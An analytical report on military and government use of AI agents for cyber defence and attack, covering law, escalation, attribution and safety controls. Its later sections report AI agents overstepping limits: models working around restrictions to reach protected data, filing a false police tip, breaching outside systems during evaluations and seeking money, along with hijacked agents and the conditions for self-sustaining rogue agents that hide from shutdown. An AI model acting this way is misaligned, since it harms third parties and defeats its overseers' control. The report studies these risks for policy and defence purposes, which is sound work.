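Officials have said most about using agents for defence. Army Cyber Command, which runs the US Army's defensive and offensive cyber operations, set up a group called Task Force Lexington in April. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that the group has planned an entire defensive team of agents. Each agent has a job that a soldier would otherwise do, and trains in an isolated environment before working on the Army's network, where people check what it does. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said that none of the agents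 had "strayed to this point" and that the Army would gradually loosen their restrictions.

*US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that all of this work still has a person in the loop. Military personnel watch agents perform routine tasks, and a governance board decides which of those tasks the agents may do unsupervised. Eubank said that an agent could finish in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months. That is about 90 times as fast, but he did not say what the work was or how long people spent checking it.

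A clean record under supervision is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. An agent that makes a serious mistake on average once in 1,000 tasks has a 61% chance of completing 500 tasks without one (0.999^500). The board could easily release such an agent from supervision before seeing its first serious mistake.

Another Army programme, Project Griffin, is meant to act on data from network sensors and carry out defensive measures automatically. More than 100 companies sent proposals, and the Army narrowed them to two. In *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (2026), an Army official worries that vulnerable agents "roaming around" the network would give adversaries something new to attack.

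Civilian agencies use agents and models to find flaws in their own systems. CISA is scanning government code with Mythos, according to unnamed sources in *Why the US cyber agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos* (The News International, 2026). A US official said the model had found vulnerabilities in classified systems during an authorised exercise (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*).

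Britain has a similar reason for automating cyber defence. ARCD (2025), a research programme that the Ministry of Defence funds through its science laboratory, says the ministry cannot add human defenders fast enough to match the volume and complexity of attacks.

### ECHOTRIBBLE

Army Cyber Command also wants to use agents for attacks. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026), published in The Intercept, describes internal documents about a programme called ECHOTRIBBLE. Its agents would navigate computer networks on their own, "identifying and neutralizing identified threats/targets".

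The Cyber Fusion Innovation Center, the US Army's partner in the ECHOTRIBBLE programme, says on its website that the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight", including on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside. Stanciuc (2026), in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*, found slides in which the software lands on a laptop, discovers other devices on the network and copies itself in a form suited to each one. Companies submitted 65 proposals, and the Army and the center chose one on 8 October.

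Only the leaked documents describe the programme as focused on attack. Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command ECHOTRIBBLE AI Agents* (2026) summarises a question-and-answer paper for contractors, which says the programme is "primarily focused" on offensive missions and that neutralising a target could mean disabling it temporarily or completely. The command did not answer The Intercept's questions about preventing accidental damage.

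ECHOTRIBBLE was still a plan when Eubank said that a person is in the loop for all current work, so it does not contradict his statement. The slides scheduled a prototype for about 23 November, six months after the start of work. But the contract was not yet in place in mid-October, so if the work takes six months, the prototype is more likely to be ready in spring 2027.

David Krueger, a machine learning professor who campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, told Biddle that giving autonomous systems a mandate to neutralise threats is "incredibly dangerous", because AI systems have already attacked unintended targets. The danger depends a good deal on whether a person or the agent identifies the threat. An agent that looks for one particular server has much less discretion than one that decides which servers are threats, and the Army's wording could describe either.

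### The NSA, China and uneven evidence

In June 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had sent about half a dozen engineers to the NSA to help it use Mythos. Dmytro Sizov, in a Ukrainian summary of the report (2026), notes that its sources were anonymous and that it was unclear whether the NSA was using Mythos in actual hacking operations. But the headline of Ferreira (2026), *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, suggests that the agency was already using the model in attacks.

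The NSA protects classified American networks as well as breaking into foreign ones, so its engineers could use Mythos extensively without attacking anyone. The reports are reasonable evidence that the agency has the model and is adapting it to its work, but not that an agent running on it has entered a foreign network.

Investigators have examined intrusions that they attribute to Chinese state-backed groups, including the 2025 campaign that used Claude, but there is no public Chinese equivalent of the ECHOTRIBBLE slides. Outsiders therefore know something about American plans and about operations attributed to Chinese groups. This doesn't show that only China uses agents for espionage, or that only the United States plans to use them unsupervised.

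### Private suppliers and the dispute with Anthropic

Unlike the weapons an army usually owns, the most capable AI models belong to companies. According to Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*, the Pentagon announced agreements in May 2026 with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The agreements prepare for the use of the companies' models on classified systems, up to top secret. A supplier can still set terms of use, change a model or decline to provide the next one.

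Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed, based on the court's opinion. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept that term, and it refused. On 3 March he determined that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days, by 2 September.

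The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so if the reports about Mythos are correct, Anthropic's engineers were helping one part of the department while the rest was under orders to remove the company's products.

Anthropic challenged the exclusion, which rests on a 2018 law about security risks in government purchasing, but on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld it by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

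The government has a real concern, because a commander cannot rely on an agent if its supplier might restrict it during an operation. But every company that keeps control of its model can impose such restrictions. Anthropic argues in its 13 October petition for a rehearing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) adds that the company objects to having had no notice or chance to respond.

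The full court had not decided by 20 November whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks it probably will, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Neither of Anthropic's prohibitions covers hacking foreign networks. The dispute is mainly about who may set limits on a model's use, so a victory for Anthropic would make it harder to punish a supplier for refusing a particular use, but would not necessarily stop the military from using agents in cyber operations.

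### Domestic authorisation

In the United States, the approval procedure for a cyber operation depends on who conducts it and whether the government intends to conceal its role. For covert action, the president must sign a written finding and the government must inform Congress's intelligence committees. Congress decided in 2018 that secret military cyber operations generally count as traditional military activity, which does not require a finding. Using the same agent could therefore require the president's signature in one operation and only military approval in another.

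Just Security reports that a presidential memorandum of August 2026 creates a programme in which authorised private companies, under federal control, may spy on and disrupt foreign cybercriminal groups. Officials are to assume that a group is not connected to a foreign government unless intelligence agencies can clearly show that it is. The memorandum prohibits operations likely to kill or seriously injure people, or to amount to a use of force, but it does not exclude AI agents.

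Just Security recommends that senior officials certify each AI system before a company uses it, that the government tell Congress about the decision, and that operations using AI be limited to a narrower set of targets. Certification would help, but a system fit for copying a gang's files may not be fit for wiping the gang's servers, so officials would also need to specify the permitted uses.

### State responsibility and civilian targets

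Under rules that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a state is responsible for what its organs do, even when they exceed their orders. The rules were written for people, but an army can hardly avoid responsibility by saying that its software chose the target. A state is also responsible for private groups that act on its instructions or under its control. If a contractor's AI agent went far beyond its mission, the state might argue that it was not responsible, but that argument would be weak if the government had authorised the company to act on its behalf.

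The law of armed conflict adds limits in wartime. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (2026), by Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues at West Point, the US Army's academy, lists four principles: distinction, proportionality, military necessity and the avoidance of unnecessary suffering. Distinction means attacking only military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

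Lawyers disagree about how far these rules cover cyber operations. Making a power station explode is clearly an attack and copying a file generally is not, but states have not settled whether deleting data or disabling a computer for a day counts. Those are the effects the ECHOTRIBBLE papers describe. Most state hacking also happens in peacetime, when other rules apply, such as respect for sovereignty and the ban on using force.

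Dotterrer and colleagues ask how a state can ensure compliance if no human is applying these principles. They also cite research led by Hauptman suggesting that agents can sometimes follow the spirit of the law without a person in the loop and may avoid errors that people make under stress. An agent may handle a familiar case better than an exhausted officer, but proportionality also requires someone to decide how much civilian harm a military gain is worth, and avoiding stress-related errors does not settle that question.

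### Can one approval cover new targets?

Suppose a country at war authorizes an agent to disable the enemy army's transport-planning system. During the operation, the agent discovers that the army books its crossings with a ferry company. Disabling the company's booking system would delay the soldiers by two days, but islanders also use it to book trips to hospital appointments.

The original approval could reasonably cover passing through Fennick's network if it allowed the agent to route through civilian machines and required it to leave them working. It cannot cover disabling the booking system. When the commander signed, nobody knew that Fennick was involved, so nobody has weighed the missed hospital appointments against the two days.

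An approval can cover machines that nobody has named, as long as they belong to a type of target that people have already considered and the agent produces only the effects they approved. A new type of target or a more serious effect needs a new decision. This is consistent with the law, which requires attackers, even after an approval, to do everything feasible to verify a target and to call off an attack when they learn that the target is not military.

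If a lawyer needs 20 minutes to review each machine, reviewing 50 new ones would take nearly 17 hours. An agent that classifies the machines itself with 98% accuracy has a 64% chance of getting at least one of the 50 wrong (1 − 0.98^50). The enemy also controls most of what the agent reads and could label a military server as a hospital's, or the reverse. A sensible compromise is to have ordinary software check each machine against a list of approved networks and to ask the lawyer only about machines outside those networks.

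An agent on an air-gapped network cannot ask a human for approval while it operates. Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2009, had the same limitation. It spread to many machines outside its target, but its makers had chosen the target in advance and programmed it to cause damage only where it found a particular arrangement of industrial equipment. A single approval could cover an ECHOTRIBBLE agent on an isolated network if its target were equally specific, but could not responsibly cover an agent ordered to find and neutralise whatever seems threatening.

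### West Point's "control deficit"

Dotterrer and colleagues use the term "control deficit" for the growing gap between what cyber agents can do and people's ability to use them responsibly. They argue that its causes reinforce each other. Operators do not trust agents that are unreliable and hard to understand, so organisations delay using them. Without experience of agents in use, officials cannot write good rules. Meanwhile, adversaries adopt the same technology, which increases the pressure to deploy agents before anyone has solved these problems.

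For attack, the paper recommends teams in which people direct the operation and agents supply speed. People should check the agents' work often enough to catch errors but not so often that they lose the speed, and the right frequency probably varies by stage. Detailed explanations from the agent help only partly, because too much detail can overload the reader. The paper expects autonomous defence to take longer, since a defending agent has to work continuously on a complicated network with incomplete information.

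Some of the paper's evidence is out of date. It cites GPT-5.2 Codex's score of zero on a test of multi-stage attacks, but GPT-6 Astra has since succeeded in 59% of attempts at Irregular's multi-stage scenarios. The paper also treats the 2025 Claude campaign as the first autonomous cyberattack, although people intervened at several decision points for each target.

The cycle may also be easier to break than the paper suggests. Task Force Lexington gains experience with agents by running them in an isolated environment and then giving them limited work under supervision, so the Army can learn how they behave before trusting them fully. This approach works less well for offensive operations, because no practice network fully resembles an enemy's.

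Dotterrer and colleagues also want AI companies to supply the military with versions of their models that lack the restrictions civilians face. They propose developing national rules first and basing international agreement on them. That order is practical, but it gives the states that deploy agents earliest a strong influence over what later counts as acceptable.

### Europe's dependence

European governments have less control over the models they might use. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, describes a US directive, in force in early July, that required Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In practice, this disabled the models for every customer. The suspension was evidently temporary, since Anthropic was extending access to Mythos 5 again later in the year. Even so, a European agency that had built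 its defences on the model would have suddenly lost them.

Csernatoni and Pawlak see a second gap in Europe's rules, which assume that attackers are identifiable humans who work step by step. Their example is Moltbook, a social network for agents on which about 17,000 people controlled more than 1.5 million agent accounts, or nearly 90 each on average. If one of those agents attacked a ministry, investigators could need far longer than the attack itself lasted to find out who was responsible and whether that person had intended it.

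They recommend that the EU monitor agents in real time, invest in AI defences and rely less on American models. Open-weight models would help reduce that reliance, because no foreign government can switch off a copy that a European agency runs on its own machines. However, these models are several months behind on cyber tasks. Many of the best are also Chinese, so the agency would need to examine them carefully before connecting them to a government network.

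The paper says that Mythos Preview struggled against a hardened, actively defended environment in AISI's tests, but those tests had no active defenders.

### Whether refusing agents leaves a state exposed

Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *The End of the Gray Zone?*, argue that human limits have kept cyber operations from deciding wars. Analysts can study only so many targets, and operators can run only so many campaigns and replace only so many exploits after use. Russia's 2022 cyberattacks on Ukraine, for example, became noticeably cruder within weeks as the initial technical resources ran out, according to Just Security. An army with agents might have kept up the pace, and a country that had refused to use them would have had to respond with human staff alone.

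Bahrami and colleagues conclude that the United States should test offensive capabilities more aggressively. Dotterrer and colleagues similarly warn that restrictions favor opponents who ignore them. Both groups have some stake in the issue, since Bahrami works for a company that builds offensive agents and Dotterrer and colleagues work for the Army.

The argument for states using agents in defence is strong because people alone are often too slow to stop an intruder's agent. A government that refused to use defending agents would be accepting losses it could avoid. The argument for using agents to find security flaws is also strong, as long as the government then gets the flaws fixed.

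The argument is much weaker for unsupervised attack. An offensive agent in a foreign network does not secure the state's own servers. It could help defence indirectly, by revealing an enemy's plans or deterring an attack, but Bahrami and colleagues themselves quote the Pentagon's 2023 cyber strategy, which says that cyber capabilities held in reserve have little deterrent effect on their own. They believe that AI will change this. Even if they are right, a state could use agents for most of an offensive operation and still require a person to approve each new kind of target. This would cause some delay, but the person could recognise a mistake before another government treated it as a deliberate attack.

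## Escalation, attribution and loss of control

A government that finds an intruder in a military network has to judge what the intruder came to do, who sent it and whether the sender still controls it. Agents could make each of these judgements harder. Escalation and loss of control can also happen separately. A war could start by accident even if every agent followed its orders, and an agent could escape its operators' control in a system that has nothing to do with weapons.

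### How an accident could reach nuclear forces

In *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, Ee, Rosen and colleagues flag an accidental nuclear crisis as one of two "tail risks", or unlikely events with extreme consequences. They argue that if agents make operations against military networks cheaper, states will probably run more of them. Some of these networks also serve nuclear forces, so an operation could disrupt the nuclear part by mistake. During a crisis, the affected state might have to respond before it could find out what had happened.

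Nuclear command and control consists of the sensors, communication links and procedures through which leaders learn of an attack and order a response. Parts of it share satellites and networks with ordinary military traffic. Suppose an agent has orders to cut the satellite link that an enemy uses to direct its supply trucks, and the same link carries missile warnings. When the warnings stop, the enemy cannot tell that the attack was meant to disrupt its supplies. Its leaders may feel pressure to use their nuclear weapons before they lose them, because an opponent planning a nuclear first strike would also want to blind their warning system.

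A Russian missile takes about 25 minutes to reach the United States, and American leaders would have to detect it, interpret it and decide on a response before it landed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that military AI could leave even less time for such decisions, and that some states might let AI decide whether to launch. Several nations have given assurances that they will not. According to the paper, it is doubtful that every nuclear power would keep to this, since the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating launch decisions. The paper also acknowledges that AI might decide more rationally than people.

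*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes escalation that emerges from the interaction of automated systems, human decisions, incomplete information and pressure to respond. This can happen without any AI system choosing war.

The number of operations matters even if each one is fairly safe. Suppose an operation against a military network has a 1 in 10,000 chance of disrupting something nuclear. A state that runs 100 such operations a year has a 1% chance of at least one accident that year, while a state that runs 5,000 has a 39% chance (1 − 0.9999^5000). Most of these accidents would happen in quiet times, when a phone call could clear them up. If crises took up 2% of the year and the busier state spread its operations evenly, its chance of an accident during a crisis would be about 1%. But states have most reason to hack their rivals when relations are bad, so more than 2% of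 operations would probably fall during crises, and the chance would be higher.

The chance that an operation unknowingly reaches systems connected to nuclear forces also depends on the attacker. The intelligence services of the most capable states have a fair idea which enemy systems have such connections. A weaker state using downloaded agents could reach the same systems without knowing their purpose.

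### The record of restraint

The main objection is that rival states have hacked each other for decades, rarely causing serious escalation, as Erica and Shawn Lonergan find in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace*. War would harm a state far more than most cyberattacks do, and governments usually have time to talk. Cyber operations are also a poor way to threaten a rival, because the target may not notice or may misread them.

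NotPetya is the hardest test of this restraint so far. In June 2017, Russian military hackers released the program in Ukraine through an update to tax software. It copied itself from network to network and within hours disabled computers at companies around the world, including the shipping line Maersk and some firms in Russia. The attack caused billions of dollars in losses, but no state treated it as a reason for war.

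NotPetya also supports the fear of accidents, because a state released a destructive program that spread far beyond its target. It was not an agent and could not revise its plan. An agent might be safer because it could check whether it had left Ukraine and stop, provided that its operators told it to check and it judged correctly. The governments that NotPetya harmed were also under no deadline. The United States and Britain took nearly eight months to blame Russia publicly, whereas leaders who had lost their missile warnings might have only minutes to respond.

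Cyberattacks on military systems have usually taken months to prepare, so a government that wanted to retaliate during a crisis often had nothing suitable ready. Agents could weaken this restraint by supplying attacks on demand. Diplomatic channels have also decayed. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and Washington and Moscow extended its use to serious cyber incidents in 2013. In 2024, the Kremlin said the link was not in use.

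The absence of past disasters is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that the Cold War stayed cold because leaders managed a continuously high risk, sometimes barely. Even with a 2% chance of nuclear war every year, the world would have had a 40% chance of avoiding one for 45 years. The paper expects AI to increase the rate at which conflicts escalate and, through false information, to make it harder for leaders to calm them, though better early warning could offset this. If twice as many incidents became dangerous and leaders' success rate in calming them fell from 99% to 98%, the risk would quadruple.

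Ee and colleagues nevertheless expect states with HACCAs to want to avoid undue escalation. This seems right for deliberate attacks, since a state that can damage a power grid more cheaply would suffer just as much in the resulting war. It is less reassuring about accidents, which can cause escalation even when no one wants it.

The age of American nuclear systems gives them some protection from cyberattack for now. Senior US commanders have called the cyber threat to them "fairly minimal", because the old equipment has few connections that an intruder could use. In hospitals, by contrast, old equipment makes attacks easier because it runs old software on a connected network. Modernisation will remove part of the nuclear systems' protection by connecting them to more networks.

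The data centres that run agents could also become targets. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that a state falling behind in AI might strike a rival's AI infrastructure, and raises the question of how escalatory such a strike would be. If an army relied on agents to defend its networks, an attack on the data centre running them could look like the start of a larger attack. States have no shared understanding of how to treat strikes on such data centres.

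### How investigators decide who was responsible

Restraint also depends on blaming the right state. Investigators begin with what the intruder left on the victim's machines, such as programs, log entries and the addresses of outside servers, and compare it with earlier cases. They also look at the language of any notes, the hours the intruder worked and who would want the stolen material. Intelligence services may add evidence from intercepted messages or informants, which they seldom publish.

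Investigators have to use this evidence to identify a machine, then the person who directed it, then any government behind that person. Each step is less certain than the one before, which is why those investigating the Taiwan operation reported signs of a Chinese-language operator but did not establish a link to a state.

Shared tools weaken the comparison with earlier cases. Suppose investigators initially see a 20% chance that a certain group broke into Fennick. If they then find a custom program that this group uses in half its intrusions and other intruders use in 1% of theirs, the probability rises to 93%. If they find ARTEX instead, and the group uses it no more often than anyone else, the probability stays at 20%.

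A shared model has a similar effect, because some habits that used to come from the hacker now come from the model. Agents also make false clues easier to plant. An agent could write its notes in Korean and work only during office hours in Pyongyang, with almost no extra effort from its operator. Imitating another group's deeper habits, such as how it moves through a network, would probably be harder.

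*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* argues that it could become impossible to attribute sophisticated cyberattacks with confidence. It contrasts them with a nuclear attack, which nobody could expect to carry out anonymously because satellites detect the launch and forensic work helps to identify the source. If cyberattackers stop expecting to be blamed, the threat of retaliation will deter them less.

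AI agents probably won't make attribution impossible, because attackers' tools were never the only evidence. Criminals who demand a ransom still have to collect it, and investigators can follow the payment. In espionage, the choice of documents stolen can still suggest who wanted them. However, an operation run by one person and a hundred agents involves fewer people who might talk, quarrel or send a careless message, so intelligence services would have less to intercept.

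### Records that expose an operator

Agents can also make attribution easier, as the files recovered after the Thai and Taiwanese operations showed. An agent's memory may contain its original instructions, in the operator's own words, and plans for targets it has not yet reached.

Investigators cannot assume that such files are authentic. An agent could produce hundreds of pages of invented plans that implicate another country, and its operator could leave them on an open server. The operator knows what happened on the victim's network, so the false account could match the victim's logs. Records that the operator does not control, such as a hosting company's bills or a model developer's account data, are better evidence.

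A developer's records can help attribute an intrusion, as a case from July 2026 shows. Fatimah (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* that OpenAI models under evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and worked out that an autonomous agent was responsible, but did not know which model powered it. OpenAI supplied that information five days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

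If the operator had been running an open-weight model on private machines, no developer would have had records to check. Stolen access keys could also lead investigators to the wrong customer.

Five days is quick for attribution but would be very slow in a nuclear crisis. The true explanation might also be hard to believe. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* stresses that there was no external adversary and that the models had in effect cheated on a test. If the models had entered a rival country's defence ministry, this explanation would have sounded like a poor excuse.

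### Agents that exceed their task

People use "loss of control" for situations that have little in common. In the mildest, an agent is still working on its owner's task but does something the owner never allowed.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach protected data, and evaded limits on its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and described the real-world impact as minimal.

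Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes another case. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page belonged to the Philadelphia police, and Claude submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder. The tip was marked as spam in the website's records, and nobody forwarded it to the police, who learned of it from Anthropic 81 days later. Anthropic calls most of the behaviours in its report "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company has cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

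Tests of hacking ability have had worse results. In one AISI exercise, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access and was running without its usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

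In September, Anthropic had assessed four other incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as a simulation despite considerable evidence that they were real. When researchers replayed parts of the run with clearer signs that real systems were at stake, the model largely continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model stopped its attack in the original run as soon as it realised that the target was real, but it continued in most replays.

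Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. This is a fair defence of a consumer product, but it offers little reassurance about an army's offensive agents, which would be given exactly that instruction. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Before taking such an action, both newer models always stated that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in this test, so their rate in a real network could be lower.

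### Agents captured by an adversary

An agent can also come under someone else's control. An adversary might take over the channel through which its operators send orders, or plant false instructions and memories in the material it reads. The adversary would then gain the agent's tools and stolen credentials. If the agent were on an isolated network and unable to report back, its operators might not find out for weeks.

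Researchers have shown that an outsider can steer an ordinary assistant, such as an OpenClaw agent, through rules saved in its memory. They have not shown that a defender could do the same to a military agent built to expect deception. It would also be simpler for a defender who finds such an agent to remove it. An intelligence service might prefer to leave it running and feed it false documents, but redirecting it against another target would be riskier, because it might return to its original instructions.

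Someone still controls a captured agent, so governments can threaten, bargain with or arrest that person. Identifying that person may be the harder problem. If a captured agent attacked a hospital, the hospital could trace the agent to the state that built it, and that state would have trouble proving that a rival had taken it over.

### Agents that sustain themselves

The other tail risk Ee and colleagues flag is a lasting loss of control over rogue HACCAs, which would keep operating against their operators' wishes. Such an agent would need everything in the table at once.

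| Requirement | Purpose | Closest evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Running the model after its operators cut it off | Groups using ARTEX ran models on stolen access keys, but people had set up the scheme |
| Money | Paying for what it cannot get free | Mythos 5 tried to pay for a phone number and failed |
| Infrastructure | Machines and accounts that can survive the loss of any one | The system used against Taiwan coordinated up to eight helper agents, but people had assembled it |
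| Concealment | Avoiding shutdown | A Hermes agent erased traces of its activity for the hackers who directed it |
| Stable aims | Pursuing the same ends for months without instructions | Claude models kept to a task their testers had set for 10 to 34 hours |

The evidence for stable aims is the weakest. Sticking to an assigned task for a day is very different from keeping an aim of the agent's own for months while its owner tries to change it. A rogue agent's aims might also drift as it rewrites its notes and starts new copies of itself, which could make it either more or less dangerous.

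Self-sustaining agents would also have to earn enough money to keep operating. Suppose each copy costs $1,000 to set up and $100 a day to run, and defenders shut down a tenth of the copies every day. A copy then lasts ten days on average and must earn $2,000 in that time, or $200 a day, to cover its running costs and pay for one replacement. If defenders shut down a fifth every day, a copy lasts five days on average and must earn $300 a day. Authorities could therefore keep a rogue population small, or make it die out, without finding every copy. Early rogue agents may well fail to cover their costs and disappear without intervention.

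Some large botnets have stayed active for years despite police action, and a rogue agent, unlike a fixed program, could adapt to attempts to remove it. Shutting down one group of machines would leave any copies in other countries running. A shutdown mechanism built in by the developer would help only if the agent could not disable it. Much more speculatively, a corrupt official or a weak state might shelter an agent in return for money, as militias in Myanmar shelter scam centres.

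Neither Anthropic's October cases nor the Hugging Face incident shows a self-sustaining agent. In both, the developer supplied the computing power, and the models were trying to finish work that people had given them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI attributed the models' actions to attempts to complete cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards to measure their maximum capabilities. The models left thousands of events in Hugging Face's records, so the incident is poor evidence that they can hide their activity.

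The more serious incidents that Anthropic assessed in September come somewhat closer to loss of control, because Mythos 5 looked for money and opened an account outside the test. But it did both to solve its exercise. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight in any of the four incidents.

The incidents make some of the conditions for loss of control more plausible. OpenAI found evidence that its training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behaviours behind the breach, which suggests that a developer could unintentionally make an agent more willing to cross boundaries. Developers may also be slow to notice such behaviour. Anthropic did not find one of its four incidents, which took place in January 2026, until August, although the model had not tried to conceal its actions.

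## Safety measures for agents that can act on networks

Some of Anthropic's models reached real systems during tests because a configuration error had left the internet connection open. A closed connection would have stopped them, whatever they believed about the exercise. Many proposed safety measures likewise limit what an agent can do instead of relying on its judgement. Others limit who can use a capable model.

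### The joint guidance of May 2026

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) contains much of the official advice on limiting agents. The directorate, Australia's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, wrote it with CISA, the NSA and the national cyber security centres of Britain, Canada and New Zealand, and CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May. The guidance is not legally binding. It advises organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", and to put resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency until standards mature. In August, after an incident involving an agent, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave individuals much the same advice.

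Governments already use agents for more than this. The US Army is preparing a defensive team of agents, and CISA itself is reportedly using Mythos to scan government code, which is a sensitive task. The guidance will therefore probably influence how organisations limit their agents more than when they use them.

### Permissions and credentials

Least privilege means giving an account only the access its task needs. In one of the guidance's examples, a company gives its purchasing agent wide access to finance, email and contracts for convenience. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits all of that access, and can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs record these as actions by a trusted agent. With narrower permissions, the attacker could have done much less with the same break-in.

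Limiting how long a credential lasts has a similar effect. The intruder at Fennick stole the backup program's key, which worked at any hour on nearly every machine. The FBI recommends replacing such permanent credentials with short-lived tokens that cover a single task. If Fennick's systems had issued a one-hour token at two in the morning, valid only for reading the servers due for backup, it would have been useless at three in the afternoon. The joint guidance adds that systems should check permissions at every request, because a program that checks only when it starts may keep relying on an approval that someone has since withdrawn.

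The evidence for these limits is good but indirect. Attacking agents relied on credentials for every successful move in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, and GPT-5.6 Sol reused a stray token in AISI's exercise, which would not have helped it if the token had expired. But neither test repeated the attack with short-lived tokens, so the results don't show how many attacks would have failed.

A token that expires after an hour also leaves an attacking agent plenty of time, since the agent can use it within seconds of stealing it. If the intruder controls the machine that requests the tokens, it can request new ones. Limits on permissions can't remove the dangerous ones that a program needs to do its job. The backup program, for example, has to be able to read the files it copies.

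### Isolation, budgets and expiring memories

Isolation keeps an agent in an environment from which it cannot reach anything important. In the four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September, this isolation was missing from the start. A small conventional program could catch this mistake by trying to contact an outside address before each run and cancelling the run if it got a response.

Complete isolation is better suited to testing than to daily use, because a security agent needs access to Fennick's network to protect it. For agents in use, the guidance recommends dividing the network into zones so that a failure in one does not spread, and widening an agent's access gradually as operators learn how it behaves.

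Limits on time, money and repeated attempts address a different failure, in which an agent keeps trying when it should stop. In the Canadian experiments, a limit of three attempts would have stopped much sooner the agent that failed the same credential task 15 times. Such limits have to cover the whole group of agents. If each agent may make 100 requests an hour and the main agent starts eight helpers, together they can make 900. These limits do not prevent harm that takes a single action, such as Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police.

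Memories can have time limits too. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency distinguishes an agent's state, which disappears when a task ends, from short-term memory, which lasts for one session. Persistent memory outlasts both, so someone has to choose when it expires. The attacker who sent Fennick's agent a false message every day had a 5% chance of planting a false note each day, and so a 79% chance of planting at least one within 30 days. If notes expire after seven days, the chance that the agent holds a false one on any given day is 1 − 0.95^7, or about 30%.

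The same rule would erase the months of login records that let the agent recognise an unusual login. A better rule would set the expiry date by source. Fennick could delete its agent's observations of its own network after a year and what the agent read in outside emails after two days. This would work only if every summary kept the label showing the source. A patient attacker could still resend the false message every other day.

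### Logs and integrity checks

The guidance describes an agent that installs software updates and has permission to write to files throughout the company's machines. When an insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, the agent does both. To prevent this, the guidance recommends that agents have no write access to logs and that a person approve any request to delete records. Other software, such as the servers the agent contacts, then has to write the log entries.

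Protected logs make it possible to reconstruct what happened if somebody reads them. Anthropic took about seven months to find one of its four incidents. According to the guidance, agents produce very large, repetitive logs from which it is hard to extract anything useful. A second agent can read the logs, but it may be vulnerable to the same hidden instructions as the first.

An integrity check compares an agent's software with an approved copy, usually by calculating a short fingerprint of each file. It can reveal that an intruder has altered the scaffold or replaced the model. The guidance also suggests that agents prove they are running unmodified code and confirm their identity again before every privileged action. These checks are much less useful for memory, which is supposed to change. When Fennick's agent closed the genuine alarm because of a false note, its software was unchanged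 from what the maker had supplied.

### Stopping an agent and everything it started

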